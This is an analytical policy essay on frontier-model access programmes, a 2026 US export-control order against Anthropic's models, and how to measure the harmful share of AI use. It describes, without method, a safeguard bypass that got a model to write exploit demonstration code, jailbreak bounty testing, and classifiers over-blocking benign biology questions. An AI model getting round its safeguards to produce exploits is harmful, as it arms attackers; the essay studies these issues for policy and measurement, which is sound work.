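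Anthropic's system can distinguish between users within one organization, whereas the CFTC puts all of a trader's positions in a commodity into one category. A bank can give its testers Red Team Access and its other security staff Defense Access, and leave everyone else with the ordinary safeguards. But a mistake by Anthropic is more serious, because it might give an intruder a tool for writing exploits, while a trader misclassified by the CFTC makes a published statistic slightly wrong.

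### Life sciences

The security programme does not change access in biology, which Anthropic has opened up much less. When users ask Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 sold to the public, a risky biology question, Anthropic sends it to a weaker model, a switch it calls a fallback. In August the company retrained the classifiers that trigger fallbacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in its tests, mainly because Fable could now answer everyday questions about health and coursework. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* notes that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained little.

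Anthropic is setting up an access programme with the US government that would open Mythos-class models to life scientists for research and drug development, and the programme has enrolled its first participants. IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that advises on AI in the life sciences, calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program and says it is invite-only, so a virologist can't apply in the way a penetration tester can. Anthropic's announcement gives no criteria for admission, so outsiders can't tell whether admission depends on something like the biosafety certificate that Wybitul proposed.

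### Trusted Access for Cyber and the Daybreak name

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026 and planned from April to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May it introduced Daybreak, a broader initiative for finding and fixing software flaws, in which trusted access was one of three levels, according to CyberScoop. In August it created two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. As of December, OpenAI describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so the two names refer to the same thing.

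Blue is for ordinary defensive work, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Red is for authorised attacks and exploit writing, and with a few exceptions, only organisations get it. Red members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model OpenAI trained for security work, but they need another approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's most recent general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, still have their ordinary safeguards when Blue members use them.

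OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red access, completed 95 percent. Blue removes an outer layer of filters, but the general model is also trained to refuse such requests. On these August figures, nearly all the additional offensive capability came with Red, so the decision about who gets Red matters most.

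An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and protect the account with a physical security key. The company Persona then checks the applicant's identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check includes a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. The ID check connects the account to a real person, and the key makes it harder for others to steal the account.

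An organisation fills in a form about its work and then completes a "Know Your Business" check, also through Persona. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says OpenAI then reviews whether the applicant is suitable. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI normally also accepts API requests only from IP addresses the organisation has listed in advance. Members aren't automatically exempt from data retention.

OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last of these resembles Anthropic's reason for choosing Glasswing partners. Anthropic's tiers rely more on credentials and authorisation. Neither company's published criteria include the share of all use that is legitimate. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse, but doesn't say there how much would be too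 much.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies have become more alike. Anthropic began with a few dozen hand-picked organisations and now accepts applications from individual bug hunters, while OpenAI, which at first promised wide access, now requires separate approval for its strongest security model.

### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use either model.

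The order covered foreigners anywhere, including those living in the United States on temporary visas and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Blocking other countries' internet addresses would have missed a Canadian working in Seattle on a visa and cut off an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the law firm HSF Kramer says the government gave it 90 minutes to comply.

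The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and an investor in Anthropic.

The government considered the finding serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model and imposed controls only after it refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, according to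 S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic disagreed about almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, called the bypass narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. After further testing, Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no extra capability. Anthropic had lost the use of its two best products and had its reputation for safety to defend, so its account needs outside confirmation. It named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

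Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government, because Kessler had cited CAISI as the source of its assessments. But safeguards that are strong overall can still have a weakness. Because Fable was Mythos with safeguards added, officials had some reason to worry about which capabilities the next bypass might release. The published evidence supports Anthropic's description of this bypass better than Sacks's, but it gives little indication of how likely a worse one was.

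On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of "trusted partners", including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked. Mythos 5 came back first because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it.

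The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. According to HSF Kramer, the company also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship.

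Like a use-share test, the order cut off honest users because of what others might do. But officials didn't have to show that misuse had passed any particular share of use, because the rule they relied on required only an "unacceptable risk". They applied it to a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for something other companies may still do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. This letter was broader than the earlier ones.

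Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the letter relied on. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for using the second provision. But the order also stopped a Canadian hospital from using Fable, and the firm found no precedent for extending the provision to every foreigner in the world.

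A more basic difficulty is that users of Fable never receive the model. They send questions and get answers, while the weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the server. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

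The government's best reply is that access may amount to a transfer if a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can reconstruct human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as an export. The comparison fits the legal text, but it may understate the practical risk because a laboratory can automate its questions.

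Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the department and thought its authority at least plausible. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might meet that definition. That argument would support controls on particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, and whether they could was the factual question in dispute.

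Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a case for stopping access before the technical argument is settled. Export law has long covered software and other intangible technology, so stopping access is the cautious course if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous capabilities. The same concern about irreversible harm supports applying any test before granting access. The argument would be stronger if the order had covered only people the government had reason to fear.

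R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints at which inspectors can track goods. That seems wrong for a model that runs on a company's servers. Anthropic cut off users worldwide within hours, while BIS sometimes takes years to record a failed inspection. But without a way to tell users apart, access could only be allowed or blocked for everyone at once.

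Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of going to court.

### Who decides who qualifies

In April, OpenAI complained about a "handful of chosen users", but its own programme also lets a private company decide who gets access. OpenAI tells people who fail verification that its support staff can't overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The programme isn't available in every region. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue members and asked them to reapply, without promising to readmit them. A freelance researcher who lives on bug bounties could lose income because of such a fault.

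The companies also have commercial ties to some of the organisations they choose. Amazon supplies Anthropic with money and computing power, and was among the first to receive Mythos Preview. Amazon had a strong case for access, since a successful attack on its cloud would affect a huge number of people. But outsiders can't check whether a less well-connected company with an equally strong case would have been given access.

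Anthropic's newer tiers are better in this respect because a testing firm can read the list of accepted credentials before it applies, and organisations other than Anthropic issue most of them. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. However, a talented newcomer may have to spend a year building a record to qualify for the tools that competitors use.

Handing the decision to the government doesn't by itself make it fairer. The 26 June letter named the permitted organisations in an annex, so access depended on being on that list. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria the department used and whether it judged every developer's models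 by the same standard. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked who could decide to restore access.

Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through the review by other departments that BIS uses for export licences, and did not need to. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary preview scheme in the June White House order, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

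Rozenshtein wants Congress to write those rules, with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. A use-share test would require someone to measure a number first, but it would have one advantage over all the lists in use in 2026. It would apply the same published number to every model, so nobody would have to choose among applicants.

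## Whether the harmful share of AI use can be measured

A use-share test requires a figure for the harmful share, which is the number of harmful uses divided by the number of all uses. Developers keep logs of what their models do, but the total depends on what counts as a use. The number of harmful uses comes mostly from automated classifiers, and if misuse is rare, they can make far more mistakes than there are harmful uses.

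### Choosing a denominator

A developer can calculate the harmful share of tokens, requests, sessions, tasks, accounts, or uses of one capability. Tokens are the fragments of text, each a few letters long, that a model processes. A session is a series of requests from a user, and a larger task, such as breaking into one company, may take many sessions.

Suppose a general-purpose model handles 10 million sessions in a day from 5 million accounts. Attackers hold 400 of the accounts and run 2,000 of the sessions, across 200 break-ins. Each attack session uses 50 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, because the attackers leave the model working for hours. Computer security is the subject of 100,000 sessions, including all the attacks. The model writes an exploit in 5,000 of those security sessions, and 1,500 of the 5,000 are attacks.

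| What is counted | Total | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 million | 200 | 0.004% |
| Accounts | 5 million | 400 | 0.008% |
| Sessions | 10 million | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| Tokens, in units of one ordinary session | 10.1 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| Security sessions | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Sessions that write an exploit | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% |

The same day's attacks make up anything from 1 in 25,000 uses to almost a third of them.

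Ordinary use is uneven too. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. One app-building conversation would outweigh about 15 explanations in a count of tokens. The choice of unit also matters when people use different products for the same task. A blog post takes a median of 13 exchanges in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool. A count of requests would give the chat or Cowork post 13 times the weight of the Claude Code post.

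Almost any amount of harmful use looks tiny as a share of a general-purpose model's total use. If the developer in the example attracts enough students and home cooks to double its traffic, the harmful share of sessions falls from 0.02 to 0.01 percent, even though the number of attack sessions hasn't changed. Even before that growth, a rule requiring 99 percent of all sessions to be legitimate would have allowed about 50 times as many attack sessions as there were.

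So a use-share test for a dangerous capability has to count uses of that capability, and somebody must decide what counts as one. In the example, the harmful share is 2 percent if the capability is defined as security work and 30 percent if it is defined as writing exploits. A developer that wants to pass will prefer the broader definition, so a regulator would do better to set the definition before anyone has seen the figures.

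### Base rates and false alarms

No developer can read 10 million sessions a day, so the first count of harmful uses has to come from a classifier. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the proportion of harmful requests it flags, and specificity is the proportion of benign requests it passes.

When harmful requests are rare, the share of requests that a classifier flags can greatly overstate the share that are harmful. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier flags 95 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of benign ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Fewer than 1 percent of the flags would be correct, and the flagged share, about 1.01 percent, would be roughly a hundred times the harmful share.

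Even a better classifier, with a specificity of 99.9 percent, would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. Specificity would have to reach 99.99 percent for about half of the flags to be correct.

The result depends on the base rate as much as on the classifier. If the original classifier were equally accurate on the exploit-writing sessions, 30 percent of which are harmful, almost 98 percent of its flags would be correct. Out of every 1,000 sessions, it would flag 285 of the 300 attacks and 7 of the 700 legitimate sessions. In practice it would be much less accurate, because a penetration tester's request for an exploit looks far more like an attacker's request than a request for a recipe does.

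### Correcting the flagged share

If the developer knows how often its classifier makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the flags to the true harmful share. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = harmful share × sensitivity + (1 − harmful share) × (1 − specificity)

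Solving this for the harmful share gives

harmful share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.010094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000094 / 0.94 = 0.0001, which is the true figure of 1 in 10,000.

It does so only because the example supplies the exact specificity. A developer has to estimate it, and a slight error ruins the result:

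| Specificity the developer assumes | Estimated harmful share | Compared with the true 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 0.116% | Over 11 times too high |
| 99.0% | 0.010% | Correct |
| 98.9% | −0.096% | Impossible, because a share can't be negative |

The formula subtracts the expected number of false alarms from the total number of flags. When nearly every flag is a false alarm, the two numbers are almost equal, so a small error in either is large compared with the difference between them. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. A developer that assumed a sensitivity of 85 percent when it was 95 would estimate the harmful share at 0.0112 percent, about 12 percent too high.

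To estimate the harmful share to within half of its true value, the developer would need to know the specificity to within about 0.005 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely would take around 18 million requests that the developer already knew were benign.

Even that wouldn't be enough, because specificity changes with what people ask. If it fell from 99 to 98.99 percent, the classifier would raise another 100 false alarms per million requests, which is more than all its correct flags. The mix of requests changes constantly. Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. It also found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If a classifier wrongly flags office work slightly more often than recipes, its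 estimate of misuse will rise at the start of each working week even if actual misuse hasn't changed.

### What the safeguard figures count

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This is the share of sessions flagged, and Anthropic didn't claim it was the share that were harmful. The figure covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation.

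Many of the flagged requests were benign because Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic reasoned that a wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through and makes a minor bypass less dangerous, since the bypass may expose only the harmless requests at the edge. In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to the weaker model, a fault that Anthropic soon fixed.

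Counting sessions instead of requests also inflates the figure. If a classifier wrongly flags one benign request in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a session of 50 benign requests has a 4.9 percent chance of containing at least one flagged request. If every session were that long, a developer with no malicious users could still report a rate of just under 5 percent.

Tests of new models are close to a natural experiment, because the companies and researchers who run them send many questions and presumably don't intend to attack anyone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their results for Fable 5. Its safeguards sent the weaker model about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index and about 35 percent of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100 percent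 of its biology and cybersecurity questions. If none of these testers was malicious, the harmful share was zero in all three cases.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable at 93 percent when the weaker model could answer the blocked questions and 56 percent when each refusal counted as a failure. The safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions. They had a smaller effect on programming by September. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its public safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with the safeguards for trusted users, scored 60.9 percent.

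In its August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its classifier blocks, and biology fallbacks fell by 85 percent. Because the rules changed, the fall doesn't mean that fewer people had bad intentions. But if the new classifier catches everything harmful that the old one caught, then at most 15 percent of the earlier fallbacks were harmful. The true proportion is probably far lower, because the remaining fallbacks include ordinary professional work in virology and drug design.

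A flagged share can also rise because the model has become more capable. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider cybersecurity margin because the model was better at hacking, but other changes left it with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic says on its current help page, which also covers Fable 5.2, that it is still trying to reduce them. A regulator who compared trigger rates across these models would mostly be tracking Anthropic's decisions about where to set the classifier.

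### The 832 banned accounts

A ban is better evidence of misuse than a flag. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared a summary of each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 matches. Of these accounts, 560 (67 percent) had used Claude to develop malware and 54 (6.5 percent) for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

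These are percentages of known offenders. Calculating the harmful share of use would require the number of all attackers and the number of all accounts, or at least of all accounts that did security work. The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic caught, because Guru and colleagues chose the banned accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. Dividing 832 by the number of Claude users would therefore give only a minimum, probably well below the true share.

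Guru and colleagues report that 80 percent of the 832 accounts, or about 666, had misused Claude Code. The share of all Claude Code users who misused it could be far smaller. If Claude Code had 5 million users, those 666 accounts would be about one in 7,500.

Guru and colleagues found that the proportion of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Suppose Anthropic caught 200 low-risk attackers in each half, but new tools increased the number of riskier attackers it caught from 100 to 255. The proportion would rise from 33 to 56 percent even if the actual number of attackers of each kind had stayed the same.

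Guru and colleagues also report that attackers used Claude more to find user accounts inside networks they had already entered, and less for phishing. This is some evidence that attackers became more ambitious, but it comes from the same 832 accounts, and a detection system that had become better at spotting intruders inside networks would have produced the same pattern. Guru and colleagues further claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but showing this would require a count of attackers, which a selection of well-documented cases doesn't provide.

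The study is more useful for showing what attackers do with a model. It also suggests that counting suspicious actions may not identify the worst users. The only account discussed in the study with the maximum risk score belonged to a state-sponsored espionage operation and used 30 of the catalogued techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

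Anthropic's September report on misuse also cannot be used to calculate the harmful share of use. It contains case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, but it does not give the total amount of use to compare them with.

### Studies of ordinary use

Anthropic and OpenAI also study samples of all their consumer traffic, which lets them estimate what share of conversations involves a given use. To protect privacy, they have a model label the conversations, and they publish only totals.

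Anthropic's tool is called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). As Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains, a researcher writes a list of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each. The researcher sees the descriptions and counts but not the conversations.

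In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the tool for the first time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved handing Claude work that affects other people or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The Oxford group found that Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to coincide with pushback from users.

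Some clusters described breaches of Anthropic's rules, but the company strongly advises researchers not to use clusters to measure how common harm is. The tool's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so the tool flags too many conversations as concerning. If Claude is asked what is wrong with each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find something wrong with all of them. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. When Anthropic checked an earlier version by hand, about 3 percent of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. That error rate hardly matters when measuring something that occurs in half of all conversations, but it is 300 times as large as a harmful share of 1 in 10,000.

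The tool's privacy rules also make rare misuse harder to measure. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 harmful ones. If those were spread over several kinds of harm, each group could fall below the tool's minimum size and be dropped or merged with another. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially after privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. A higher minimum would better protect users' privacy but make rare misuse even harder to detect.

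Before handing over the results of three studies, Anthropic redacted or removed clusters that accounted for 4.3 percent of conversations in Stanford's, 3.9 percent in Oxford's and 3.0 percent in METR's, mainly to hide how people had got around its safeguards. These percentages don't measure the harmful share of use. They could be too low because Anthropic left in most of the clusters about other misuse, or too high because a removed cluster may have contained many innocent conversations.

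Anthropic recommends multiple-choice classifiers instead of clusters for estimating how common something is. This is sound advice for common behaviour, but measuring rare misuse this way still requires knowing the classifier's specificity to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

OpenAI's figures are even less suited to the purpose. According to the first version of its method notes, from early 2026, OpenAI samples 100,000 consumer messages a month from adults' accounts, classifies them automatically, and adds random noise to keep individual messages private. It then rounds each share to three decimal places, so a harmful share of 0.0001, or about ten of the sampled messages, would round to zero. The notes also list no category for harm, so a student's homework program and a criminal's exploit would both come under "Technical help".

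OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, extends the series to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool, Codex, so it misses much of the use that matters most for hacking. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that making and analysing images and other media is the fastest-growing use, at 7.8 percent of messages, and that people over 35 are sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that, in an earlier study, OpenAI removed messages from banned accounts before analysing the rest, which makes sense for research on ordinary customers but excludes known offenders from the count.

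Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who helps lead the AI Observatory, a project that collects real conversations for public study, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Anthropic's 2026 pilot answers part of the criticism, since the outside groups chose their own questions and may publish unwelcome results. But they relied on Anthropic's tool to read the conversations and had no way to find out when Claude misjudged one.

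### Hidden intent and undetected misuse

With dual-use work, even a careful reader often cannot tell a harmful request from a benign one, although the examples so far have assumed otherwise. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. A request for help with either could come from a drug company or an attacker, and Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

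Reading more conversations doesn't help when the text doesn't show whether the use is harmful. Suppose an auditor reads 600 exploit-writing sessions chosen at random. In 360 there is good evidence that the target's owner agreed, in 60 the user is plainly a criminal, and the other 180 are unclear. The harmful share of the sample is then somewhere between 10 and 40 percent. If the auditor reads 6,000 sessions and finds the same proportions, the range will be just as wide. The CFTC has the same problem with the small futures traders whom nobody classifies.

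The auditor needs information from outside the conversation to narrow the range. When a model runs commands itself as an agent, the logs may include the address of the computer it is probing, and the auditor can ask that computer's owner whether the test was authorised. The auditor can also ask the user for a contract. Both steps resemble an end-use check, and a refusal to answer would again be informative. Neither works well in biology, where there may be no target to identify until someone has made the organism.

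Auditors never see some misuse because no system flags it. Developers measure how much misuse their systems catch by attacking their own safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers to single requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. These results show how well a classifier handles techniques that testers know about. Real attackers may use others, and their attempts aren't labelled as successes or failures.

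A second detection method can find misuse that the first one missed. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a press feature about Anthropic's researchers, describes how Clio found a network of bots using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam. The company's safety classifiers had not detected the network.

Ecologists use the overlap between two separate samples to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. Suppose classifiers find 100 malicious accounts, a separate search finds 50, and 25 accounts appear on both lists. The classifiers found half of the accounts that the search found. If they also found half of all malicious accounts, there are 200 in total, and neither method found 75 of them. This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. An attacker skilled enough to evade one is more likely to evade the other, so the estimate is probably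 too low.

### Random audits with human review

The most direct way to measure the harmful share is to pick requests at random and have people read them. Random selection avoids the bias of targeted export checks. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers who read 160,000 would expect to find about 16 harmful ones, enough to estimate the share to within about 50% of its true value. At two minutes per request, the review would take one person roughly three years, which a large developer could easily afford.

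The developer can save most of that effort by using its classifier to sort the requests first. Suppose the earlier classifier flags about 1 percent of requests, and reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random from those it flagged and 30,000 from those it passed. They would find about 94 harmful requests in the first group, which gives a good estimate of the misuse that the classifier catches. They would most likely find none in the second group. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a random sample of *n* items contains no bad ones, the true rate is very probably below 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The total harmful share is then very probably between about 1 and 2 in 10,000, and the reviewers have read a quarter as many requests as they would have without sorting.

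This method doesn't require anyone to know the classifier's specificity in advance, because people check the flags. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly judge one benign request in 1,000 to be harmful, the audit of 160,000 requests will produce 160 false cases alongside the 16 real ones. A second reviewer who reads only the suspected cases will remove most of the careless errors, but both reviewers may make the same mistake where the text is ambiguous.

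An audit also needs records. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept requests to Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, then deleted them in almost all cases. Thirty days is long enough to draw a random sample, but if a company discovers a break-in three months after it began, the record of the session in which it started will usually be gone. The sample would also exclude organisations that are exempt from retention. Other organisations may avoid the models altogether because of retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to evaluate Fable 5 because it didn't want to leave its secret questions on Anthropic's servers.

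Users might reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations so that a regulator can measure the share of harmful use. Anthropic kept people from reading conversations in its outside studies for this reason, and found that the resulting errors were hard to catch. An audit has to give up some privacy to get reliable labels, although 40,000 requests would be a tiny fraction of a large model's traffic.

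### What can be measured well enough

A developer can count exactly how much of a capability's use comes from users it has verified. If verified security teams run 4,500 of the 5,000 exploit-writing sessions in a day, the verified share is 90 percent, and the developer can calculate it without reading the sessions or guessing at intent. The verified share is only a proxy for the legitimate share, because a verified tester can attack a former client and an unverified maintainer may be honest. But a regulator could check it from account records, and it would be hard to get wrong by a factor of ten.

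False positives are also fairly easy to measure, at least for known kinds of work. A developer can ask a few hundred hospitals or software teams to record every blocked request for a month, or run benign test questions as Vals AI did. The results describe only the people and questions tested, but a regulator would learn roughly how much legitimate work a restriction prevents.

An audit can set an upper limit on the share of all traffic that is easily recognised as misuse. If reviewers read 300 random requests and find nothing harmful, they can be fairly confident that this share is below 1 percent. Such an audit takes little work, but it is nearly useless for a general-purpose model, because harmless requests, such as those for homework help and recipes, would keep the share below 1 percent even if every attacker in the world used the model.

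Surveys of victims don't rely on the logs. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring about undetected misuse, but it doesn't rule out a modest rise. If each poll had asked 1,000 people and 10 percent had reported an incident in June, an increase to 12 percent in September would have been within the margin of error. Polls of adults also miss attacks on companies, and nobody can use the number of victims to calculate what share of a model's users are criminals.

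An audit of one narrowly defined capability comes closest to providing the figure a use-share test requires. In the sample of 600 exploit-writing sessions, the legitimate share was between 60 and 90 percent, give or take a few points for sampling error. That is precise enough for some thresholds. The capability would pass Posner and Weyl's standard of one half and fail a 99 percent standard. If the law required 75 percent, the audit wouldn't be enough to settle the case, and the outcome would depend on whether the developer or the regulator had to prove what the 180 unclear sessions were for.

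## How severity and uplift change the acceptable share

Even if an audit shows that between 10 and 40 percent of exploit-writing sessions are harmful, a regulator still has to decide how much harmful use is too much. That depends on how much good a legitimate use does and how much damage a harmful one does.

### The break-even share

Call the benefit of one legitimate use *b*, the cost of one harmful use *h*, and the fraction of uses that are harmful *q*. On average, each use then brings a net gain of

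(1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × *h*.

Access does more good than harm when this is above zero, which happens when

*q* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

Put another way, there must be more than *h*/*b* legitimate uses for every harmful one. The table shows the limit when a legitimate use is worth $100.

| Cost of a harmful use | Break-even harmful share | Legitimate uses needed per harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 1 |
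| $10,000 | About 1% | 100 |
| $1 million | About 0.01% | 10,000 |
| $1 billion | About 1 in 10 million | 10 million |

Posner and Weyl's threshold of one half is right only if a speculative contract does exactly as much harm as a hedging contract does good. A law requiring 75 percent legitimate use would make sense if a harmful use did three times as much damage as a legitimate use did good, and a law requiring 99 percent would make sense if it did 99 times as much.

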